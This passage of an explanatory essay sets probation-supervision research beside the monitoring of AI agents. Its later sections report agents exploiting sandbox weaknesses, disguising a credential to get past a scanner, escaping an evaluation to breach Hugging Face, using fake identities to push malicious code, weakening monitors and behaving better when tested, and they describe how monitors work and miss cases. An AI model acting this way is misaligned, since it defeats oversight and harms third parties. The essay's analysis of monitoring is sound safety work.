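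The two sets of studies also differ in quality. The surveillance-only set includes RAND's experiments in Texas and the Philadelphia trial of high-risk men. The treatment set includes the early evaluations of Georgia and New Jersey, where judges had sent mostly low-risk people to the programs. WSIPP shrank its treatment estimate from −0.205 to −0.156 under its policy of adjusting for study methods. But it is hard to know whether the adjustment was large enough, and the "100%" chance of a net benefit doesn't seem to reflect that uncertainty.

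Sorting programs into the two sets also takes some judgment. WSIPP counts Georgia's program as surveillance with treatment, although it was the model for the surveillance programs of the 1980s. Two of RAND's publications appear in both sets, presumably because WSIPP put some of their sites in one set and some in the other. For the treatment set, WSIPP also cites a trial of an internet program for depression in teenage girls, which is surely a mistake, though it may not have affected the figures.

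### A meta-analysis with more randomized trials

Gill's dissertation on the Philadelphia low-risk trial also contains a meta-analysis of intensive supervision. Her searches produced 30,591 hits, which she narrowed to 21 reports containing 47 evaluations. Thirty-eight were randomized trials, and the other nine either used matched comparison groups or had lost too many participants to count as sound randomized trials.

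These are her results for the randomized trials. The last three rows combine arrests and convictions.

| Outcome or type of program | Trials | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 21 | 0.93 (0.74 to 1.17) |
| Conviction | 27 | 0.98 (0.85 to 1.13) |
| Technical violation | 16 | 1.54 (0.99 to 2.39) |
| Reoffending, surveillance programs | 15 | 0.92 (0.73 to 1.16) |
| Reoffending, surveillance and treatment | 17 | 0.93 (0.73 to 1.17) |
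| Reoffending, treatment programs | 6 | 1.20 (0.84 to 1.72) |

The increase in technical violations is not quite statistically significant. If 40% of people on routine supervision had a violation, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean that about 51% of those on intensive supervision had one.

Programs that combined surveillance with treatment did no better than programs that used surveillance alone. Programs built mainly around treatment did worse, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Five of the six treatment trials came from the same evaluators, apparently those of England's IMPACT study in the 1970s, so they provide little evidence about modern therapy.

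Study design may explain much of the disagreement with WSIPP. Gill's nine weaker studies had more favourable results, with odds ratios of 0.83 for arrests and 0.60 for convictions, though neither was statistically significant. Seven of those nine tested programs combining surveillance with treatment, compared with 17 of the 38 randomized trials. Pooling the two designs will therefore tend to make treatment look better, even if the real cause is bias in the weaker studies.

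Gill also found no sign that larger increases in supervision helped more. The odds ratio for reoffending was 1.08 in programs that more than doubled the number of contacts and 0.91 in those with smaller increases.

The arrest results behind her averages varied about three times as much as chance alone would produce, so some programs probably reduced arrests and others increased them. She tested whether differences in philosophy, offenders' risk levels, caseloads or drug testing explained the variation in reoffending, and none clearly did. She concluded that researchers should study what officers do in their meetings with offenders, because the number of meetings had explained so little.

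### Young people under intensive supervision

A 2018 review by Bouchard and Jennifer Wong examined 27 studies of young people in intensive probation or aftercare (supervision and support after custody). Both kinds of supervision had a favourable effect on reoffending when studies measured alleged offences, but an unfavourable one when they measured convicted offences.

*Aftercare programmes and intensive supervision probation*, a summary by the College of Policing (the professional body for police in England and Wales), counts arrests, charges, referrals and contact with the police or courts as alleged offences. It counts convictions, court proceedings and imprisonment as convicted offences.

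A detection effect doesn't easily explain this pattern, because closer watching should have increased alleged offences too. One possibility is that courts deal more harshly with young people who reoffend under intensive supervision. Another is that the two averages come from different studies, so they may reflect different programs. The unfavourable result could also be chance, since CrimeSolutions reports that the difference in convicted offences for intensive supervision, based on 15 studies, was not statistically significant.

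Other reviews of juvenile programs disagree with each other. Sarver, Molloy and Butters pooled 13 studies in 2012 and found a small but significant benefit, with an odds ratio of 0.88. In 2019, WSIPP found no significant effect across 11 studies. These programs often included tutoring, counselling or job training, so the mixed results aren't evidence that adding services reliably makes intensive supervision work.

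### RAND's link between treatment and recidivism

The idea that treatment, rather than surveillance, reduces recidivism draws heavily on RAND's research. Petersilia and Turner found that people who took part in more programs, such as counselling and employment, had 10 to 20% lower recidivism. But RAND randomly assigned people to intensive supervision, not to these programs, so those who took part in more of them may have been less likely to reoffend anyway.

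This kind of selection can easily produce a gap of that size. Suppose half of the people on a caseload are keen to change and have a 25% chance of arrest, while the other half have a 40% chance. If 60% of the keen group and 30% of the rest join a program that has no effect, 30% of participants will be arrested, compared with about 35% of everyone else. The program will appear to cut recidivism by 13%.

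Early arrests add to the problem, because someone in jail can't attend counselling. To find out whether treatment works, researchers have to offer it to people chosen at random.

### The trial of therapy classes in Philadelphia

Philadelphia's probation department ran a trial of weekly meetings for high-risk men in which one group got both the intensive supervision and a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. This therapy teaches people to notice the thoughts that lead them into trouble and to respond differently. CrimeSolutions' *Choosing to Think, Thinking to Choose* describes the course as 14 weekly classes of about two hours, taught by specially trained probation officers. The men learned to weigh the consequences of their choices, set realistic goals, control anger and handle stressful conversations, including those with police.

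After a year, 33.9% of the men assigned to classes had a new charge, compared with 40.5% of those under intensive supervision alone, according to Hyatt. The 95% interval for this difference of 6.6 percentage points is about 0.3 to 12.9 points, so the true benefit could be substantial or almost nothing.

The course was meant to prevent violence, but there is no sign that it did. In the therapy group, 13.8% of the men were charged with a violent offence, compared with 13.4% of the controls. *Even a Little Bit Helps*, the 2017 article on the trial by Barnes, Hyatt and Sherman, reports that the benefit was mainly in nonviolent offending. CrimeSolutions nevertheless rates the program "Ineffective" because no single type of offence showed a significant difference. That rating seems too harsh because the program probably reduced offending overall, although the evidence for this is weak, since only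 one of several outcomes was significant, and only barely.

Only 55% of the men assigned to the classes attended any, and 35% finished the course within a year. Many were in jail, had absconded or had moved to another unit. If the classes helped only the men who attended at least one, the benefit for those men would be 6.6 ÷ 0.55, or about 12 percentage points. Hyatt's own adjusted estimate for nonviolent offending is 18.8%, close to the result of dividing 6.6 by the 35% who finished. That calculation assumes the men who dropped out gained nothing from the classes they attended.

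The two groups were supposed to receive equal supervision, but the therapy group had slightly more. Its members completed 21 office visits on average, compared with 19 in the other group, and took 8.6 drug tests, compared with 6.6. One reason was that the classroom was on the same floor as the testing laboratory, so students could take a test during the break.

This produced a small detection effect in the trial. Men assigned to therapy failed an average of 2.9 drug tests each, compared with 1.9 for the controls, but the share of tests failed did not differ significantly (37% and 34%). Counting only failed tests would have made therapy appear to increase drug use. The therapy group did significantly better on tests for PCP, a drug the department associated with violence.

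Among the men under ordinary supervision, 41.6% had a new charge. Intensive supervision alone barely changed that figure, but adding therapy classes lowered it by several percentage points. This is the clearest evidence that treatment can achieve something surveillance does not. However, the classes did not undo the extra jailing that came with closer supervision. During the year, 66% of the men assigned to therapy went to jail, about the same as under intensive supervision alone, compared with 55% under ordinary supervision.

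### Smaller caseloads in three places

Treatment might also help indirectly, if officers with fewer cases have time to find out what each person needs. In *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Reduced Probation Caseload Size*, Jalbert, Rhodes and colleagues (2011) looked for agencies whose officers already scored each person's risk, concentrated on the high-risk cases and directed those people to suitable services. They then studied what happened when such officers had smaller caseloads.

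Researchers in Oklahoma City randomly assigned volunteer officers to small or regular caseloads, but many of those with regular caseloads dropped out. The researchers had to combine the remaining officers with colleagues who had never volunteered, so the study was no longer a randomized trial. They compared how each group's results changed after one group's caseloads fell. Officers in the reduced-caseload group averaged 54 cases, and the others averaged 106.

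CrimeSolutions' *Reduced Probation Caseload in Evidence-Based Setting (Oklahoma City, Okla.)* reports that people supervised by officers with small caseloads were 30% less likely to be rearrested within two years. They also received more treatment. Technical revocations rose but remained rare, at about 5%. The two groups differed somewhat, since 42% of the small-caseload group had a history of alcohol or drug abuse, compared with 30% of the other group. CrimeSolutions lowered its rating from "Effective" to "Promising" when it reviewed the study again in 2022.

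RAND had found many more returns to prison under intensive supervision in Des Moines, Iowa. Jalbert and colleagues studied Polk County, which includes Des Moines, by comparing people just above and just below the risk score cutoff for getting an officer with a small caseload. Those just above the cutoff, who got these officers, had 26% lower recidivism for all offences and 45% lower for property and violent offences. Technical revocations were about equally common in both groups.

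The Polk County result is less certain than it appears because Jalbert and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which check only whether smaller caseloads reduce crime. The test for all offences gave a p-value of 0.037. A standard test, which also checks for an increase, would roughly double that to 0.074, making the result no longer significant. The result for property and violent offences would remain barely significant.

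Jalbert and colleagues used the same method in four large Colorado court districts with more than 31,000 people on probation, and found that smaller caseloads did not reduce recidivism. They had chosen Colorado as an early adopter of the practices they were looking for, but concluded that its officers had not fully implemented them.

That could well be why Colorado's results were worse, but differences in treatment don't consistently match differences in results. In a summary table, Jalbert and colleagues report similar rates of treatment on both sides of the cutoff in Polk County, where recidivism fell, although elsewhere they say the small-caseload group received more help. In two of the Colorado districts, people with less busy officers received more treatment but did not reoffend less. How well officers match people to services may matter more than how many services they provide. Jalbert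 and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't settle this because they never compared trained officers with untrained ones.

### Risk, need and responsivity

The practices Jalbert and colleagues looked for come from a model of rehabilitation that the psychologists Andrews, Bonta and Hoge set out in 1990. It has three principles:

- **Risk:** give the most intensive services to the people most likely to reoffend, and very little to low-risk people.
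- **Need:** work on problems that contribute to crime, such as drug abuse, attitudes that excuse offending, and friends who offend. Leave low self-esteem or emotional distress alone unless it gets in the way.
- **Responsivity:** teach in a way that suits the person. Cognitive behavioural methods generally work best.

Under this model, Ray's officer would first assess how likely he is to reoffend. If his risk is high and cocaine contributes to his offending, she would arrange drug treatment and therapy. If his risk is low, she would mostly leave him alone. A failed drug test would be both a violation and a reason to review his treatment.

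Philadelphia halved visits for low-risk people without a detectable increase in new charges, which fits the advice not to spend much on them. But its weekly meetings did not help high-risk men, and Gill found that intensive programs did about equally well whether or not they concentrated on high-risk offenders. These results don't contradict the risk principle, which is about services, but they do mean that a high risk score alone is a poor reason to add surveillance.

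There is less evidence for the other two principles. The Philadelphia course targeted thinking and anger and used the recommended teaching method, and it probably reduced offending a little. Nobody compared it with a course that targeted other problems or taught in another way, so the trial can't show that following the principles caused any reduction.

The department also didn't try its classes with ordinary monthly supervision. If the classes work equally well without the weekly meetings and zero-tolerance policy, the department could have achieved the same reduction in new charges without jailing so many more men.

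## What monitoring of AI systems has recorded

AI developers also have to decide how closely to watch their systems and what to do about small breaches. In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, greatly expanded its monitoring after several of its own systems got around security restrictions. The new monitoring caught more misconduct, and caught it sooner. It is much less clear whether it reduced harm, partly because OpenAI changed its models and what they could access at about the same time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had a serious incident that July and found most of it only by going back through its records.

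### What monitors inspect

Most of this monitoring concerns agents. An agent is an AI model with tools that let it run commands, edit files and sometimes use the internet, often for hours without a person's involvement. Suppose an agent's task is to make a program run faster without going online. A monitor, which is often another AI model, can inspect:

- **Actions:** the commands the agent runs, the files it opens and the connections it attempts. A blocked attempt to reach a website would show up here.
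- **Written reasoning:** the text the model writes while working through a problem, called its chain of thought. It might mention looking for another way online before the agent tries one.
- **Internal activity:** the numbers the model computes as it produces each word. Small programs called activation probes check them for patterns associated with misconduct.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors that read an AI system's written reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran an experiment in which agents attempted a second task alongside their ordinary one (*Progress Report*, 2026). Another model reviewed the agents' actions and flagged those that seemed to be doing something extra. The reviewing model's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent.

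The number of flags can change because monitors see more or less, even if agents behave the same. Some safety researchers think OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). If monitors flag such a model less often, it may be behaving better, or it may just be leaving less evidence, which would be the detection effect in reverse. If developers penalize incriminating reasoning during training, a model may also learn to leave it out and still act the same way.

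### How OpenAI paused and restored a model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. The model often kept trying when a security restriction blocked it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to an internal channel, but the public rules for the task called for posting them on a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on the public site. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model disguised the credential and told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner.

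OpenAI's existing controls mostly checked one action at a time, and each step in a sequence like this can look acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions better in long sessions and made it easier for users to see what the agent was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user if it finds signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. The user can let the work continue if the alarm is false.

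OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low-severity. But it gave no counts, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The model also didn't always repeat its original misconduct in the replay.

Some of the "low-severity" examples sound worse than the label suggests. An agent explored other live machines for no good reason and tried, but failed, to get into some that belonged to other employees. Another time, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. Either action might have been more serious if it had worked. OpenAI doesn't explain how it rated severity, and a rating based on outcomes would group a failed attempt at something dangerous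 with a harmless mistake.

Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards. This is its best evidence of less harm, but it is weak, because the retraining may have produced the result instead of the monitor, and the monitor could have missed some incidents.

The number of sessions also matters, but OpenAI doesn't report it. If 3% of sessions involved serious circumvention, a sample of 100 would still have a 5% chance of containing none. Finding none in 10,000 sessions would make even a rate of 0.03% unlikely.

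### An evaluation without monitors

In the same month, agents escaped an isolated environment during one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's misconduct monitors were not running on that evaluation, according to *OpenAI*, an article on the Spanish-language technology news site Diario TI.

OpenAI saw no serious circumvention where its new monitor was running, but this does not show that monitoring made the difference. Agents in a cybersecurity exercise are more likely to attack something than agents doing ordinary research, whether or not they are monitored.

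OpenAI extended its monitoring in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) requires monitoring for evaluations and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. The requirement covers runs that use tools and involve models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, it covers every use with tools.

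OpenAI also made its response to flagged activity stricter. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under the arrangement OpenAI described in July, the user decided whether a paused session should continue.

This monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the models it watches. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI didn't say how much of its total computing the monitors cover, so the total computing power used for monitoring is unknown.

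By October, the monitoring worked in four stages, which Diario TI and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describe:

1. Activation probes scan the model's internal activity and flag anything that might be a problem.
2. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. If the reviewer is suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the full history and run code to check the evidence.
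4. For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The most sensitive training runs and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer.

OpenAI's monitoring coverage grew so much in a few months that raw counts of flagged behaviour from before and after can't show whether its agents improved. A rise in the counts could be due entirely to more of the behaviour being detected.

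### False alarms and missed cases

OpenAI set its probes to catch as many problems as possible, accepting false alarms as a result. It had also made its earlier session monitor cautious at first, and kept adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI did not report a false-alarm rate in its July or August post.

That rate matters because serious misconduct is probably rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions contain serious misconduct, and a monitor catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will raise about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. If a second review clears 95 of the false alarms and keeps all nine real ones, almost two-thirds of the remaining alarms will be real. A developer that counted every flag from the first monitor as serious misconduct would report about 11 times as many cases as there were.

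Missed cases are harder to count, but OpenAI estimates them by sending the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag. If the probes clear 100,000 pieces of activity and the reviewer finds three real problems in a random 5,000, the probes have probably missed about 60 in all.

A random sample like this can also track behaviour over time, because the number of problems found in it doesn't depend on how sensitive the probes are. That number still depends on the reviewer, so OpenAI would need to use the same one throughout or have a new one recheck old samples.

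### The UK test runs

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. To find out the most that the models could do, it gave agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations.

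| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs had at least one such action. The other five models had none, but this is only mildly reassuring, because 44 independent runs without an incident are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

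The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent's sustained effort, so they do not amount to 19 separate incidents.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. It acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance kept the agents from succeeding, so the lack of harm doesn't make the conduct minor.

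The rate of 10 in 122 applies to unusual conditions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse their internet access, and errors in some of the instructions implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution. These conditions don't fully explain the behavior, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

The misconduct began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system. AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

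AISI then searched the records of all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert review. The initial discovery was in one run, and this search, done after the agents had stopped, brought the total to 19 actions in 10 runs. AISI is now auditing past evaluations too. Any more cases it finds will raise its count for earlier months, even though what the agents did then hasn't changed.

### Whether small deviations came first

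In the Hugging Face incident, a lesser breach came before the serious one. OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment. The alert would have come more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to stop them.

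The replay is a fairly easy test because OpenAI expanded the system in response to the incident being replayed. Diario TI reports that nobody has published an independent check of the result.

A new incident in September was a better test. A model in training found a way to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days to strengthen its safeguards.

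The monitoring can work quickly in practice. No one knows whether it prevented serious harm in September, because OpenAI intervened before anyone could see what the model would have done next. Similarly, when judges imprison people for technical violations, no one can see what those people would have done if they had stayed free.

These cases also can't show how often a minor deviation leads to a serious one, because they were noticed only when something serious happened or seemed about to. A fair test would compare later events in all sessions that had an early minor deviation with those in sessions that did not. A minor deviation here means an action outside instructions or policy that causes no serious harm by itself.

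Suppose 50 of 1,000 sessions have an early minor deviation, and five of those 50 sessions later turn serious, as do five of the other 950. The risk is 10% in the first group and about 0.5% in the second, so an early minor deviation would be a strong warning sign. Even so, 45 of the 50 warnings would be false alarms, and half of the serious cases would have no early warning.

### Whether agents recognize a test

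Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, reported with OpenAI in September 2025 that models misbehave less when they recognize they are being tested. Test results could therefore make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

In AISI's runs, the bias could be in the opposite direction, because an agent that treats real people as characters in an exercise may attack them more readily. AISI describes its evidence so far as mixed, and can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real or how much they believed the situation was fictional.

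OpenAI's long-running model also showed failures in internal use that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's explanation is that it had designed those tests for models that worked for shorter periods. The tests may also have missed the failures partly because the model recognized that it was being tested, but OpenAI's explanation is simpler.

AI agents might also interfere with a monitor, or behave differently when they detect one. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring during two internal coding tasks, and that the company does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

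### How to measure harm separately

Neither AISI's account nor OpenAI's July and August posts compare harm under lighter and heavier monitoring. METR varied the strength of the monitor in its experiment, but reported detection rather than harm.

A developer could measure how monitoring affects harm by randomly assigning sessions to lighter or heavier monitoring, then auditing all of them in the same way. The audit would count serious misconduct equally well in both groups, whatever the monitors had flagged.

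If serious misconduct occurs in one session in 1,000 and heavier monitoring halves that rate, the trial would need about 47,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A large AI developer could probably supply that many sessions, which is far more than the number of people probation departments could enroll.

The harder problem is that lighter monitoring might let a capable agent do real damage. Running the trial in a simulated environment would avoid that risk, but the agents might recognize the test and behave better than they would in real work.

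## Where the comparison between offenders and AI systems holds and fails

Without a trial that measures harm, the case for or against heavier inspection of AI systems rests partly on analogy. Research on probation suggests this argument:

1. More inspection finds more deviations.
2. Most of those deviations are minor.
3. Minor deviations may not predict serious harm.
4. Responding to deviations has costs.
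5. So heavier inspection may add recorded failures without adding safety.

The conclusion follows, but it is weak, because heavier inspection could also catch the few serious deviations in time to stop them. RAND's trials found little sign of this benefit for offenders. It is more likely for AI systems, for reasons that mostly don't apply to probation.

### More inspection finds more deviations

A monitor that reads twice as many sessions will normally find about twice as many deviations, even if agents behave as before. The exceptions occur when the extra monitoring doesn't cover the activity where deviations happen. In Los Angeles, many more meetings hardly raised the share of people with violations, possibly because the county seldom tested for drugs. Similarly, a developer could read ten times as many of its agents' final answers and learn little about the commands they ran.

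Intensive supervision also produced violations by adding rules, and restrictions on AI agents can do the same. OpenAI's long-running model disguised a login credential to get past a scanner while trying to obtain other systems' successful but private solutions to a problem. Without the scanner, there would have been one less violation to record, but the model would still have been trying to take those solutions. By contrast, a probationer who misses an appointment required only by intensive supervision may have done nothing else wrong.

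### Most deviations are minor

Some of the deviations OpenAI found were minor. In one, its model started a second coding session with a setting that skips approval checks, although it didn't need that setting.

The model's unauthorized public post is harder to classify. It contained a better method for a public contest in training small language models. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but several contestants had already seen it, and a series of record-setting entries used the method. This did no obvious harm, but if the results had been confidential, the same breach would have been an irreversible leak. A count of minor deviations therefore includes some that were harmless only by luck, much as counts of technical violations include some real crimes.

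Most deviations are probably still minor. But that judgment depends on who rates severity and whether they look at single steps or whole sessions, so developers should be careful about treating it as a fact about their agents.

### What a minor deviation predicts

Technical violations seem to predict new crimes moderately well. Nobody has yet shown how well an AI agent's minor deviations predict serious ones, and the question is slightly different for software.

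When Ray, the invented probationer, fails a drug test, his officer learns something about Ray but almost nothing about the next person on the caseload. A developer may run a million sessions on copies of one model, so a deviation in one session is evidence about all of them. For example, the developer might learn from it that the model tends to ignore instructions late in long tasks. But if every copy has that tendency, the deviation may not help the developer decide which session to stop.

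The kind of deviation probably also matters. In some of the RAND data, absconding seemed a worse sign than a failed drug test. An agent that disables a monitor or looks for a way around it might likewise be riskier than one that forgets an instruction. This is a guess from a loose analogy, but a developer could check it against its own records.

### What responding costs

Responding to violations requires hearings and jail beds from a probation department and takes freedom from the people it supervises. Most responses to an AI agent's deviations use fewer resources and do less harm. A false alarm usually just delays the user.

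Developers bear a larger burden when they change how they work. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold after that. In remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had also moved a lot of computing power to its new monitoring systems.

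Staff who review an AI monitor's alerts can run short of time, as California's probation officers did, and the time they spend on harmless alerts leaves less for dangerous ones.

### A million sessions

Suppose a developer's agents run a million sessions in a month. In 10,000 of them the agent commits a minor deviation, and in 10 others a serious one. A monitor finds every deviation in the sessions it inspects, but it can't distinguish the serious ones from the minor ones, so a person has to review what it finds.

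If the monitor inspects a random 1% of sessions, it will find about 100 of the 10,000 minor deviations and have roughly a one in ten chance of finding any of the 10 serious ones. If it inspects every session, it will find them all. The count of recorded deviations will be a hundred times higher, even though the agents haven't changed. Anyone who treats that count as a measure of danger makes the same mistake as a judge who takes the extra failed drug tests in an intensive program as proof of extra drug use.

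The ratio of minor to serious deviations also stays at 1,000 to 1, so heavier inspection hasn't made any single alert more informative. At ten minutes per alert, one person needs about two days to review 100 alerts and about ten months to review 10,010.

Now suppose staff have time to review only 500 alerts a month, and that they get to half of the serious ones before the agent does any damage. The table shows how much the outcome depends on which alerts they review and when. In the sorted cases, a second program ranks the alerts and puts eight of the ten serious deviations in its top 500.

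| Inspection and review | Alerts reviewed | Serious deviations reviewed | Stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of sessions, every alert | 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| All sessions, 500 random alerts | 500 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All sessions, 500 sorted alerts | 500 | 8 | 4 |
| All sessions, 500 sorted alerts, reviewed after the sessions end | 500 | 8 | 0 |

Sorting the alerts makes review 16 times as effective. If staff review the alerts too late, they can't stop anything, however well the program sorts them, but they could still use what they find to repair the model.

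Sorting can't replace inspection, because the ranking program can only rank what has been inspected. With a 1% sample, even perfect sorting would help stop almost none of the serious deviations. Stopping most of them in this example therefore requires heavier inspection, but heavier inspection achieves little until the developer can also sort the results quickly.

### Inspectors who choose where to look

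Government inspectors face this choice between doing more inspections and better targeting the ones they do. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules in the United States, is responsible for about 8 million workplaces. OSHA and its state partners can visit less than 1% of that number, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

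Extra inspections only slightly improved industrial plants' compliance with pollution limits in an experiment in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator to double the rate of inspection at some plants, and chose the extra visits by lottery. These random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own visits did. The regulator, when it used its own judgement, inspected half the plants less than once a year and might inspect the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times.

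Duflo and colleagues used the results to build a model of the regulator's decisions. In the model's simulations, visits that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. The simulations are less direct evidence than the experiment, but they explain the disappointing result well. The regulator still had poor information about pollution, so better measurement would have improved its choices.

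Random safety inspections in the United States had more success. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were in the lottery but not selected. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell 9.4% relative to the others (95% interval 2.1% to 17.7%). *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that each inspection in a federal OSHA program reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years, and that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

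The federal result is less certain than it looks. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded a trial of the program, reports that the main preplanned analysis covered 13,251 workplaces and found a reduction of only 3% (p = 0.07). That analysis compared workplaces chosen by lottery with those not chosen. But inspectors reached only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, and within three years they had also visited 24% of the others. A rough correction for both problems gives an effect of about 5% per inspection, still well below 9%.

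OSHA also did some sorting before the lottery, entering only workplaces with high injury rates, generally two to four times the national average.

Even a 5% reduction would be better than what RAND found for intensive supervision. One plausible reason is that when an inspector finds a machine without a guard, the employer can remove a cause of injuries by fitting one. Jailing someone for a missed appointment doesn't remove a cause of burglary. The daily alcohol tests in the 24/7 Sobriety programs are closer to a safety inspection, because drinking is part of the offence.

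### Blocking an action and repairing the model

An AI monitor can sometimes do better than a safety inspector, because software can hold an agent's command until the monitor has checked it. Probation officers can almost never check an act before it happens. Ray's officer learns about his drug use afterward, and she would have no chance to review a burglary before it took place.

Blocking also restricts an AI agent much less than jail restricts a person, because it stops only one action or session and the agent can go on with harmless work. Closer supervision of people may push some of them towards crime through lost jobs or resentment, but reading an agent's logs has no obvious equivalent effect.

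Blocking an AI agent's harmful actions works only when the monitor detects the danger early enough. If an agent can do serious damage with a single command, the monitor must check commands before they run, which slows every session. A persistent agent may also try another route after being blocked.

The other advantage is that a developer who finds a fault in one copy of a model can retrain the model and replace every copy, whereas one offender giving up cocaine does not make others on the caseload give it up. OpenAI reports that improving its model's results on tests it built from earlier incidents led to safer behaviour in real use, but it gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

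A developer can repair common faults after inspecting a small sample of sessions, but needs to inspect far more to find rare ones. Suppose one fault causes 3,000 of the 10,000 minor deviations in the million sessions. A random 1% sample would contain about 30 examples, which is probably enough to diagnose the fault. If another fault causes all 10 serious deviations, a 1% sample has about a 10% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance.

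Copies of a model also share any faults that nobody finds, so a developer's misjudgment affects every session, whereas an officer who misjudges Ray is wrong about only one man. Correcting a model is also risky, because training it against the deviations that monitors detect can teach it to conceal them.

### When one failure is very costly

Minnesota's analysts assigned an average cost to the offences that intensive supervision prevented. The average cost of an AI system's serious failures could be much harder to estimate, because one rare failure might account for nearly all of the total.

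In the million-session example, suppose the monitor costs 10 cents per session and each review costs $10. Inspecting every session and reviewing 500 alerts costs $105,000 a month. Good sorting stops four serious deviations a month, at about $26,000 each, while random review stops one every four months, at $420,000 each.

Whether that is worth paying depends on what a serious deviation costs. Suppose 99 in 100 cost $10,000 each and the other costs $100 million. The average is then about $1 million, so inspection with good sorting prevents about $4 million of damage a month. But with only ten serious deviations a month, a given month has a 90% chance of containing no $100 million case. A developer that looked at a typical month would put the average cost at $10,000 and wrongly conclude that inspection was a waste of money.

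This is a strong reason to inspect AI systems more heavily than probation research alone would recommend. The same reasoning can justify almost any amount of inspection if someone imagines a large enough disaster, so it matters whether the monitor would stop the worst case. An agent that could do $100 million of damage may be unusually good at avoiding a monitor. If the monitor stopped only 1% of the worst cases, instead of the 40% it stops overall, the expected benefit would fall from $4 million a month to about $140,000, barely more than the cost.

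### Privacy and the interests of AI systems

Intensive supervision intrudes on people's privacy with drug tests and unannounced home visits. A court can defend the intrusion as punishment or as a way to prevent crime. If it doesn't prevent crime, the court can defend it only as punishment, and that defence is hard to apply to an AI system.

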